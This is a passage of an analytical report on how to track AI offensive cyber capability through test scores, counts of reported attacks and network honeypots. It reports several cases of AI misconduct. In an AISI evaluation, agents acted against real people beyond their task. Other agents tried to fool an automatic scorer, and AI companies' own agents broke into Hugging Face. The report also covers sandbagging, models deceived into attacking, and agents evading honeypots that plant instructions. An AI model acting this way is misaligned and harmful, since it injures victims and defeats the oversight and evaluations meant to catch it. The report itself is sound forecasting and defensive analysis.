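The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, disputes that there was a jump and argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. That is weak evidence about hacking, because the test covers a different skill and no score can pass 100%. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) takes the opposite view, as its title indicates.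 The dispute matters less for planning than it seems, because models exactly on the 4.7-month trend would still become almost six times as capable in a year.

A sensible planner would check whether the defences would be ready under each of several doubling times, including one shorter than any yet measured. A plan that works only if the doubling time is eight months relies on an estimate that AISI abandoned within three months.

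### The second clock

Most of the models in these results are closed, meaning their developers keep them on servers they control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The best open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones, so it matters both when a closed model first gains an ability and when an open-weight model does.

AISI measures the gap by matching results. It gives an open-weight model 70 of its single-skill tasks, with five attempts at each, and looks for closed models with similar success rates. The gap is the time between the release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched two closed models from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

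The gap was wider on whole attacks. GLM-5.2 got as far through The Last Ones as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than one released seven months before it. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are closer to what an attacker would have to do.

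Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment on 23 July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

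Kimi K3 had nearly caught up with the best closed models at moving through a weakly defended network, but it was far behind at writing difficult exploits. Its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about five months earlier. Its one complete attack came about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one. But on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

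This assessment was preliminary. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. They also note that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. The safeguards on the closed models would hinder an ordinary criminal, while Kimi K3's would do little, so the gap such a person would find in practice is smaller than the measured one.

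If open-weight models trail GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, by four to seven months, a downloadable model will be able to solve Zero Energy between March and June 2027. It could happen earlier, because GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release, also solved the range. But AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps, and Kimi K3's exploit results are a reason to doubt that they will do so within that time.

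### Why the later date may matter more

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can do any of this, so whatever it can do stays available. Users can also usually remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

Low prices make an unreliable model more dangerous because the user can keep trying. At advertised rates, a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt independently had the one-in-ten chance of success that Kimi K3 showed, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert someone.

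Recent British experience fits this account. On 24 November, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of access to other models. It added that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new. The rise started within about three months of the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If a lack of cutting-edge ability had been holding attackers back, one would expect the rise to have started soon after April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

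The resellers complicate the argument, because they give criminals access to closed models. State hackers don't need to wait either. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its own closed coding agent. It was the first publicly reported large attack that AI mostly ran by itself. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive.

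Accidents inside AI companies can happen before a model is released. At Hugging Face, an unreleased model did most of the damage. Anyone tracking AI hacking abilities should therefore record three dates for each one: when a developer first sees it in internal testing, when customers can buy it, and when anyone can download it. These dates roughly mark when the risk begins from accidents, from well-funded attackers, and from everyone else.

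### How scores mislead

None of AISI's ranges has yet had a security team that watches the network and responds, and one of them, The Last Ones, doesn't penalize models for setting off alerts. The results could therefore greatly overstate the models' ability, since the NCSC observed in March 2026 that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests need active defenders for this reason. The omission matters less for targets like dental practices, which don't have people watching their networks at night as banks do. An attack that stopped 2,700 small firms for a day would still count as a large incident.

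Another flaw in Zero Energy was a setup mistake that gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, much as if an attacker had already gained a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is therefore good evidence of how well the models move through a hardened network, but poor evidence of whether they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately. In real networks, someone else may already have broken in. RAND saw one AI model build on progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved it time and money.

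The token limit has the opposite effect and can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, because without a limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. On its ranges, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. A failed test shows only that the model failed within its limit. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. An attacker who expects to earn millions from a break-in would spend more than a few hundred dollars, so anyone who records a score should also record the budget.

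Testers usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and the company vets people who want fewer restrictions. The Zero Energy result is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but a much better one to what could go wrong in a company's own laboratory or what downloadable models may do a few months later.

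Tests also become less informative as models improve. AISI's longest single-skill task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Once a model completes all six, the test can't show whether its time horizon is 15 hours or 150. The answers to old tests may also be public. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned about the old flaws in training, though the new ones may be harder. The higher score may be more relevant to attacks on unpatched machines, because those attacks use known flaws.

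Some harder tests can still measure progress, which a test can't do once models get perfect scores. FrontierCyber, made by the security company Irregular, has 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Liu and colleagues call this sandbagging, which they define as deliberate underperformance that hides a model's true abilities, often to avoid oversight. Sandbagging makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one. High scores can also mislead, as the agents in July had hoped to pass their test by fooling the automatic scorer. Testers can reduce this risk by checking the final result directly, for instance by confirming that the data left the protected database. They have no equally simple check for sandbagging,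 so a forecaster should treat a sudden drop in a model's score as a reason to investigate, not as good news.

Finally, an incident during testing can halt the tests. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most evaluation work until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

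The pause came at a bad time because OpenAI had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber ability in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI applies that label if a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI published its supporting evidence on 1 December, 116 days later. A monitoring body that relied only on AISI's scores would have had almost four months' less warning than one that believed OpenAI's announcement.

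### Have scores come before attacks?

The simplest way to check is to put dated test results next to dated events.

| Date | Test result | Outside the tests |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No model has completed The Last Ones | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign, aimed at about 30 organisations |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes it | |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 completes it once in ten attempts | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
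| August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out critical ability in Astra | |
| September 2026 | | On 22 September, no rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching |
| November 2026 | | On 3 November, still no matching rise in exploitation; on 24 November, the NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models solved Zero Energy | |

A model first completed a whole range seven months after the espionage campaign, so that milestone would have given no warning of it. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work, but people chose the targets, stepped in at a few points, and had to check its output because it sometimes invented results. A supervised attack evidently needs less ability than an unattended one. NCSC figures from March 2026, after the campaign, showed the best public models completing just over half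 of a simulated company attack.

The Hugging Face break-in came 95 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks came about two months after that. Test scores have only gone up, so a rising score would have come before any event, and this timing is little evidence that scores predict attacks.

The record of attacks is also unstable. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were patching at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported no comparable rise in exploitation either. Three weeks later the NCSC dated its marked rise to September. These statements may all be correct, because AI-assisted attacks can increase while total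 exploitation stays flat. But a forecaster comparing the scores with attacks would have concluded in October that the scores did not predict attacks, and might conclude in December that they gave a few months' warning.

A score for the cheapest model that can reliably get through a badly defended network may predict attacks better than a record set by the best model on the hardest range. The NCSC found attackers using old weaknesses. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. None of this required the ability to defeat Zero Energy.

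One possible indicator is how many times out of ten a downloadable model completes The Last Ones within 100 million tokens, with a threshold of five. In July, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt. The threshold is a guess, and AISI would have to keep running an old test that the best models have already solved, which testers are reluctant to do.

It would at least allow a proper test of whether the first appearance of an ability or its free availability does more to drive attacks. If first appearance matters more, attacks on well-defended organisations should increase in the months after November 2026. If free availability matters more, the increase should come only after a downloadable model catches up, perhaps in the spring of 2027. Forecasters can record both predictions now, but they first need to define "well-defended".

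## Counting reported attacks that used AI

To test either prediction, researchers have to count real attacks the same way before and after a new ability appears. No one can observe every attack, so the count has to start from published cases, and it will change whenever publishers change their reporting habits.

### Who reports the cases

AI companies can see most clearly what a model did in an attack, because they keep records of its instructions and actions. But each company sees only its own models and chooses which cases to publish. Security firms work from the files and logs that attackers leave behind, and usually have to infer the AI's part. For example, TrendAI analysed three campaigns that included autonomous and AI-assisted attacks (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). Google has both kinds of evidence, since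 it makes the Gemini models and owns the security firm Mandiant. Governments hear from victims who would never go public, but they rarely name those victims or describe the attacks in detail.

Several public databases collect these reports. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database had reached 1,140 incidents of all kinds in 2025, while a mostly automated OECD tracker was adding about 330 reports a month. The OECD tracker works from press articles. Its entry *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) gives a newspaper article's account as the reason for classifying the case as an incident, so the entry adds no new evidence. MIT also runs a tracker, which applies an AI classifier to the AI Incident Database, and warns users that the underlying reports depend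 on what people submit.

The databases also differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database includes cases in which AI companies' own agents misbehaved, such as the flood of malicious packages at RubyGems that researchers linked to OpenAI's agents. Hackmageddon lists such cases in a separate timeline, *Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Keeping them separate is better because the number of accidents like the Hugging Face break-in depends on how a few companies run their tests, while the number of deliberate attacks depends on thousands of criminals and spies.

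### From directed to unattended attacks

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The agent helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. In November Anthropic described the espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People directed both attacks while the AI did much of the work, so both were supervised.

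Security researchers criticised the November report for naming no victims and including no technical traces that other defenders could search for. Some also doubted that the campaign was autonomous. A headline collected by the AI Incident Database described it as one that "still required a ton of human work", which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that people made the main decisions. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem, because no outsider could check the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The Guardian, the New York Times and many smaller outlets covered the campaign, but they were reporting Anthropic's announcement, so the case has only one original source.

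Google's 2026 reports describe more advanced uses of AI in attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to use a zero-day against many targets at once. Google found the exploit first and worked with the vendor, which may have prevented its use. Google had high confidence that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. That is an inference from the code's style, and the attack would count only as assisted. AI agents had a larger role in the theft of cloud credentials in the second quarter, doing most of the work in under six hours.

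In November Google announced that it had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server, together with data stolen from victims. The system watches for software updates, works out which flaw each one fixes, writes an exploit and uses it on machines that haven't been updated. Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had hit, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Google believed this was the first fully automated attack, but *AI Hacking Incidents*, updated the next day, already listed 25 such attacks. The most likely explanation is that Google's claim covers finding the flaw as well as breaking in, while the catalogue uses a looser definition. Anyone counting these attacks over time should therefore classify every case by the same written rule and ignore claims that an attack is the first.

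Switzerland's first cases followed within days. Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice of 24 November, reported successful attacks on companies and operators of critical infrastructure, with no failed attempts. Two days later, the agency's director said in a broadcast interview that there had been five confirmed attacks, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three had targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, without major disruption. The agency did not explain why the figures changed, but it may have received a fifth report in between. The notice describes agents that plan and carry out their own next steps, but also says that they gave "assistance", so it is unclear whether people supervised these attacks.

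The AI search company Perplexity published the most detailed evidence of autonomy. An attacker spent about two weeks in late October and early November trying to steal credentials from the company and failed. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the attacker had left more than 10,000 files open on its own server, and Perplexity read them. In one campaign, a single agent gave itself 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours, or about one every four minutes, and ran up to 14 at a time. A person could not realistically have approved each step at that pace. The agent also marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, then later returned to 19 of them to try something new. The files also showed that the agent had broken into two other companies.

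### What the catalogue contains

*AI Hacking Incidents* records 5 cases in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It grades 146 of the 289 as "confirmed". Another 110 are "strong", meaning a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as code style. The other 33 are "suspected", because the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own word.

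These totals cover more than break-ins. All five cases from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, and so do at least ten of the 27 from 2024, including frauds in which a fake executive asked for money on a video call. Such frauds can be very costly, but most don't involve unauthorised access to a computer, so a series about autonomous attacks should leave them out.

The catalogue also undercounts older attacks, which makes the growth look too steep. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, writes that he built the site over the few weeks before 18 November 2026, so he collected the cases from 2023 and 2024 two or three years later, when minor reports are harder to find. The recent figures are still changing. Miessler's newsletter gives 286 cases, with 174 in 2026, which is three fewer than the site listed that week. The site is updated in place, so a forecaster who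 uses the catalogue should save a dated copy.

### How much of the rise is real

The total more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the two kinds of case it includes grew at very different rates. The catalogue's category "AI did attack work" includes both semi-autonomous cases and those that AI ran alone, so it roughly matches this report's definition of an autonomous attack.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 17 November | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
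|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported cases | 27 | 80 | 177 | 2.2 times |
| AI only assisted | 27 | 67 | 98 | 1.5 times |
| AI did attack work | 0 | 13 | 79 | 6.1 times |
| Share in which AI did attack work | 0% | 16% | 45% | 2.7 times |

The total count can rise because there are more attacks or because journalists and security firms write more about AI. The autonomous share removes the effect of extra coverage, provided that the coverage increases equally for autonomous and other attacks. If the whole increase in the total came from more reporting, autonomous attacks would have grown by a factor of 2.7 instead of 6.1.

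However, attention may not have grown equally. By 2026 a fraudulent email written with AI was hardly news, so publishers may have stopped reporting many assisted attacks. The 2026 share would fall back to 16% if there were about 407 assisted cases instead of 98. For that to be the true number, publishers would have had to ignore three of every four assisted cases that they would have reported a year earlier. That would be a big change, but it is possible, so the share alone can't settle the question.

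The rise in autonomous cases from 13 to 79 is harder to attribute to reporting alone, because publishers would have had to become six times as likely to report an autonomous attack. Anyone who found one in 2025 already had a strong reason to publish it, since such an attack made headlines around the world that year. But investigators have probably become better at recognising these attacks. They now know the common tools by name, and Perplexity identified the one used against it, an open-source program called Cairn, from the attacker's files.

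Weak claims don't explain the growth in reported cases. If people had started to blame AI without good evidence, the share of cases graded as confirmed should have fallen as the total rose. It barely changed, from 52% in 2024 (14 of 27 cases) to 51% in 2025 and 2026 together (131 of 257).

But a case can earn the top grade, "confirmed", solely because a company described misuse of its own model. Independent reporting helps control for one publisher's mistakes and motives, but only 57 of the 289 cases, about a fifth, have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. If the same fifth applied to the autonomous cases, about three from 2025 and 16 from 2026 would have independent support, which is still an increase, but from a very small base.

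Based on these figures, autonomous attacks appear to have grown about threefold to sixfold between 2025 and 2026. The lower figure seems safer for planning until more cases have a second source. Evidence of this growth also comes from organisations with different motives, including a victim, an AI company, a competitor's investigators and several governments. For example, Italy's national response team described cases it had seen itself in which agents broke into many systems within hours, according to The Hacker News.

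The governments' evidence is less independent than it seems, because the Italian, Swiss and British agencies all published within the same few days of November. The Swiss agency is in constant contact with its foreign partners, and a warning from one agency can prompt others to look for attacks and victims to report them. All five Swiss cases reached the agency within days, at least some of them voluntarily. This could mean that attacks suddenly increased or that victims had just learned whom to call.

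More autonomous attacks don't necessarily mean more attacks overall, because some criminals who would have attacked anyway may have handed the work to agents. The catalogue's cases therefore shouldn't be added to the usual number of attacks. In September, Martin still reported no rise in attacks to match the rise in patching. Such a shift would still matter for the chance of a large incident, since an agent can run many attacks in parallel.

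### Reporting delay

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November, about two months later. The attack on Perplexity became public about a month after detection. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that the attacker created its first accounts between 24 and 28 October and that Perplexity's system flagged the activity on 2 November. The Swiss cases became public within days.

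Because of such delays, counts for the latest months in any series are too low. Comparing months at the same age and estimating the missing cases corrects for this. Suppose past months reached, on average, 60% of their final count four weeks after they ended. If a new month shows 12 cases at that age, the best estimate of its final count is 12 divided by 0.6, or 20. If an older month's final count was 16, the number of cases has probably risen by 25%, but comparing 16 with the unadjusted 12 would show a 25% fall.

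These percentages are invented, and finding the real ones requires the saved copies described above. Those real figures would also need regular updates, because a new reporting law or one company's decision to publish faster would change them.

### Incentives to publish

Publishing a case can be good for business. Perplexity credited its own agent product with noticing the attack, so the disclosure also advertised that product. The two companies that the same attacker did break into had less to gain from publicity, and Perplexity did not name them. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. AI companies have mixed motives, since a misuse report shows that they monitor for abuse but also that their product helped a criminal.

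Defenders are therefore likely to publicise failed attacks when they have a result to present, while successful attacks are likely to become public when someone other than the victim finds out. Four of the five reported Swiss attacks succeeded, but the true success rate may be lower than 80%, because organisations that fended off an agent may not have noticed the attack or may have seen no need to report it.

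A few publishers also have a large effect on the monthly figures. All five cases that the catalogue dates to February 2024 involve state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Microsoft announced them together. Three of the six cases from October 2024 come from a single OpenAI report. These two publications account for eight of that year's 27 cases. Counting publishers as well as cases is one safeguard, because a rise reported by ten organisations is much more convincing than the same rise in one company's annual review.

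### Attackers who run their own models

An AI company can't report an attack that didn't use its servers. According to Otto, exploit_agent used a mixture of leading models and models the attackers hosted themselves, so no provider could have records of the whole operation. The reports don't name a model in 170 of the catalogue's 289 cases, so there is no obvious provider to ask.

Even when attackers use a company's servers, they can hide among its customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were buying anonymous access through middlemen and automatically creating accounts to exploit free trials. The agent that attacked Perplexity was looking for credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several companies. With stolen credentials, its requests would have appeared to come from a paying customer.

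As open-weight models improve, AI companies will probably see a smaller share of attacks. Their misuse reports could then show a decline while the real number rises. A monitoring body can watch for this by splitting the series by who first found each case. If AI companies find fewer cases while victims and governments find more, attackers have probably moved to models they run themselves.

Investigators can still find these attackers in other ways, including through the traces that agents leave on networks. But much of the evidence about both exploit_agent and the attack on Perplexity came to light because the attackers had left a server open to anyone, so every count probably misses more careful attackers.

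### The measure to track

Counting attack tools would be easier than counting attacks, and the Swiss agency reports that the number of AI hacking agents available online almost doubled between October and late November. However, most such tools never appear in a known attack. Investigators have seen only 14 of the 154 open-source tools in Miessler's index used in real operations, by 26 groups of attackers. New tools also replace old ones quickly. The NCSC singled out one called Artex, reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, but told Martin's readers to expect that "different tools come and go".

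The best basic measure is the number of confirmed autonomous break-ins per quarter, excluding fraud with faked voices, failed attempts and AI companies' own accidents. Each entry should record who published it, whether anyone else has confirmed it and how many organisations the attackers got into. The share of attacks that were autonomous is a useful check, because if the count rises while the share stays flat, increased reporting is the more likely explanation.

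This count helps estimate how common autonomous attacks are, but it works poorly as an alarm. The catalogue's monthly average of cases in which AI carried out attack work rose from 1.1 in 2025 to 7.5 in 2026, doubling about every four months. At that rate, the count would soon pass any fixed threshold and stay above it.

A better indicator than the total number of reported attacks is the largest number of organisations that a single autonomous operation has broken into. A total counts an attack with one victim the same as an attack with hundreds, and increased reporting of small attacks inflates it much more. A large incident under the second test requires more than 2,700 victims. In August 2025, the largest published figure was 17. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reported that one hacker's agents had breached more than 100 company websites.

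A reasonable warning level would be 270 organisations, a tenth of the number in the definition. Because a break-in doesn't always disrupt a business, a second trigger could be an autonomous attack that halts normal operations for a day at ten or more organisations. Both numbers are guesses. No published case clearly meets either trigger, but attackers may already have passed the first, because Google gave no victim count for exploit_agent and Italy's "large number of systems" is too vague to compare. Publishers could reduce this uncertainty by giving a range, such as 100 to 500 victims, without identifying the victims.

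The alarm would work best against a criminal group that expands over several months. With a reporting delay like Perplexity's, it would go off about a month after the operation that triggered it, which is too late to help against a worm that spreads in an afternoon.

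## Watching network traffic for AI agents

Network traffic reaches an observer within seconds, while published cases can reach a forecaster a month after the attack. GreyNoise runs a worldwide network of decoy systems and sells the resulting data. Its *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* reports that when someone tried to use a zero-day against a Citrix product on 24 September 2026, the company's sensors labelled the attempt as malicious within seconds, before the flaw was public. It is harder to work out who or what sent the traffic, and whether it means that something worse is coming.

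### What an outside observer can see

Sensors and honeypots record scans, login attempts and requests, including exploit attempts. For each one, an observer can usually see the time, the source address, the targeted product and what the visitor sent. If a honeypot lets the visitor in, the observer also sees the commands that follow. The observer cannot see the attacker's model, instructions or other targets. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) concludes that AI assistance is often invisible in such records, so attacks that use it are probably more common than any security company can prove.

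Counts of source addresses can be misleading because a sender that doesn't need a reply can give a false address. In one week GreyNoise saw 242,666 new scanning addresses that appeared to be in Hong Kong, nearly half of all the new ones. GreyNoise's *Threat Signals* notes that 99.7% of them never completed a connection, so there may have been few real machines behind them. DShield, which pools reports from volunteers, once saw its daily count of sources rise from 271,050 to 592,926 in two days. DShield's *Increase in Number of Sources January 3rd and 4th* concluded that the addresses were fake. A single block of addresses accounted for about 94% of the increase.

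Programs that visit a website identify themselves by name, but nothing in the request proves that the name is real. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies) while looking for files of passwords and keys. Requests under six of the names came from the same 824 addresses. Traffic labeled with an AI company's name may therefore come from an ordinary script.

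### Do spikes in attacks come before new vulnerabilities?

Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. GreyNoise (2025) examined 216 spikes in attacks on these devices since September 2024 to see whether they come before the disclosure of new vulnerabilities in the same technology. It reported that a disclosure followed 80% of the spikes within six weeks and 50% within three.

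A spike was a "significant" rise in scanning, password guessing or exploit attempts, though the announcement gives no figure for "significant". Most of the activity was attempts to exploit old, known flaws. GreyNoise suggests that attackers may find new flaws while trying old methods, or that they may be listing machines to attack once a new flaw turns up.

The 80% is the share of spikes that were followed by a disclosure, which is neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. Calculating a hit rate requires the number of disclosures that came without a spike, which GreyNoise's announcements don't give. They also don't include how often a disclosure followed six weeks with no spike.

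This is a serious gap, because some makers of edge devices disclose vulnerabilities often. Suppose a vendor discloses one every 26 days on average, at random. The chance of at least one disclosure is then 1 − e^(−42/26), or 80%, in any six weeks and 55% in any three. Spikes unrelated to disclosures would produce almost the same figures as GreyNoise's. The 26-day rate was chosen to fit those figures, so the example doesn't show that the finding is a coincidence. But GreyNoise saw the pattern only in products from eight vendors, after filtering out ambiguous cases, and vendors that disclose often are the most likely to show it by chance. Anyone could check this by counting those vendors' disclosures.

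GreyNoise's follow-up study, *Ten Days Before Zero*, provides better evidence. It covers 18 vendors over 103 days, from mid-December 2025 to late March 2026. It defines a spike as a period of several days with above-average activity against one product, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Of 104 spikes, 68 (65%) were followed by a disclosure from the same vendor within six weeks, and about half of the 104 were followed by one within three weeks. If disclosures arrived randomly at a steady rate, a 65% chance of one within six weeks would imply only about a 41% chance within three. Disclosures therefore seem to cluster after spikes, although some clustering would also occur if some vendors disclose often and others rarely. GreyNoise says its statistical tests ruled out coincidence.

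The median lead time was 11 days, though CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* gives nine. The 68 successes are not independent, because they preceded only 33 vulnerabilities. Eight came before one Cisco flaw and six before one SonicWall flaw.

| Main activity in the spike | Spikes | Followed by a disclosure | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
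| Scanning | 42 | 57% | 12.1 days |
| Password guessing | 18 | 56% | 7.8 days |
| Attempts to run code on the device | 12 | 42% | 9 days |

The lead times in the table come from SC Media. Attempts to run code look the most alarming but were the least often followed by a vulnerability disclosure, though 12 spikes are too few to be sure. The number of sessions (separate connections) gave better warning than the number of source addresses. When both rose together, the lead time was 21 days. GreyNoise advises against expecting a vulnerability when only the number of addresses rises.

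In GreyNoise's study, about two-thirds of traffic spikes were followed by a matching vulnerability disclosure within six weeks, a less regular pattern than the company's founder, Andrew Morris, suggested when he told CyberScoop, "This is like clockwork now." A disclosure is also only a step towards an attack, and analysts can't tell from a spike whether people, scripts or AI agents caused it.

### A honeypot for AI agents

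Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, tried to find the agents themselves by running decoy servers that appeared to accept remote logins (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The servers' messages contained instructions that a language model might follow and an ordinary script would ignore, so any visitor that followed them was a possible agent. Response time helped to rule out people, because the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds and a person needs longer to read and type.

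Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* logged 8,130,731 interactions in about three months and found eight possible AI agents, or about one per million interactions. At least one was probably a person playing along, since the pauses often exceeded ten seconds. By December 2025 the project's dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and three that had passed both tests. Ten of the 14 came from three addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

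These numbers probably understate the use of agents. Servers that are open to everyone attract opportunists, whereas the attackers in the September 2025 espionage campaign targeted about 30 chosen organisations and had no reason to touch a decoy. The detection method has also become less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that planted instructions are unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately reveal the trap. If Palisade's count had stayed flat through 2026, it could have meant that agents were still rare or that the test no longer detected them.

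Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as credentials, but first ask the visitor to name its model and write a short justification, much as real company systems do. The researchers combined the stated names with the style of the writing to pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, they picked the right harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands) out of four in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped identify them.

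The researchers ran the agents themselves in these experiments, so every visitor was an agent. The results don't show how well the method would separate agents from scripts and people on the open internet. If it works there, it could track the share of hostile agents that run on downloadable models month by month, which published reports mostly lack. That would help to test whether making a capability freely available leads to more attacks.

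Agents can also learn to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack agent recognised common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and 19% without the clues. Honeypots might therefore mostly catch careless attackers who leave such clues out.

The newest honeypot results measure something slightly different, the demand for free or stolen AI computing. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that looked like badly protected AI servers. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked what the servers offered, such as which models were available, and just 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to write something. Attackers need AI computing to run agents, but people who just want a cheap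 chatbot also look for it.

### Traits that investigators attribute to agents

Most of the examples come from two campaigns in 2026. Palo Alto Networks investigated one of them, in which an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek tried and failed to break into one product. The agent then compared how many installations ten other products had, chose a new target and checked more than 50 systems in parallel. It failed there too, and then accidentally exposed its operator's files to the internet.

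In the other campaign, someone used hundreds of agents to break into at least 440 servers running PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, between 31 August and 2 September. GreyNoise identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. Once the full campaign began, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files from the campaign, including software for sorting failures and retrying.

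| Trait | Example | Could an attacker drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name | Agents that name their own model | Easily |
| Careless traces | The operator's exposed files | Easily, once the operator notices |
| Speed | 11 organisations in 26 seconds | Easily, but the attack takes longer |
| Repeated failed attempts | Two products tried without success | Not at will, but better models fail less |
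| Many sessions at once | More than 50 systems checked in parallel | Only by attacking fewer targets at a time |
| Change of plan after a failure | A new product chosen after the first one failed | Hardly, because adapting is the reason to use an agent |
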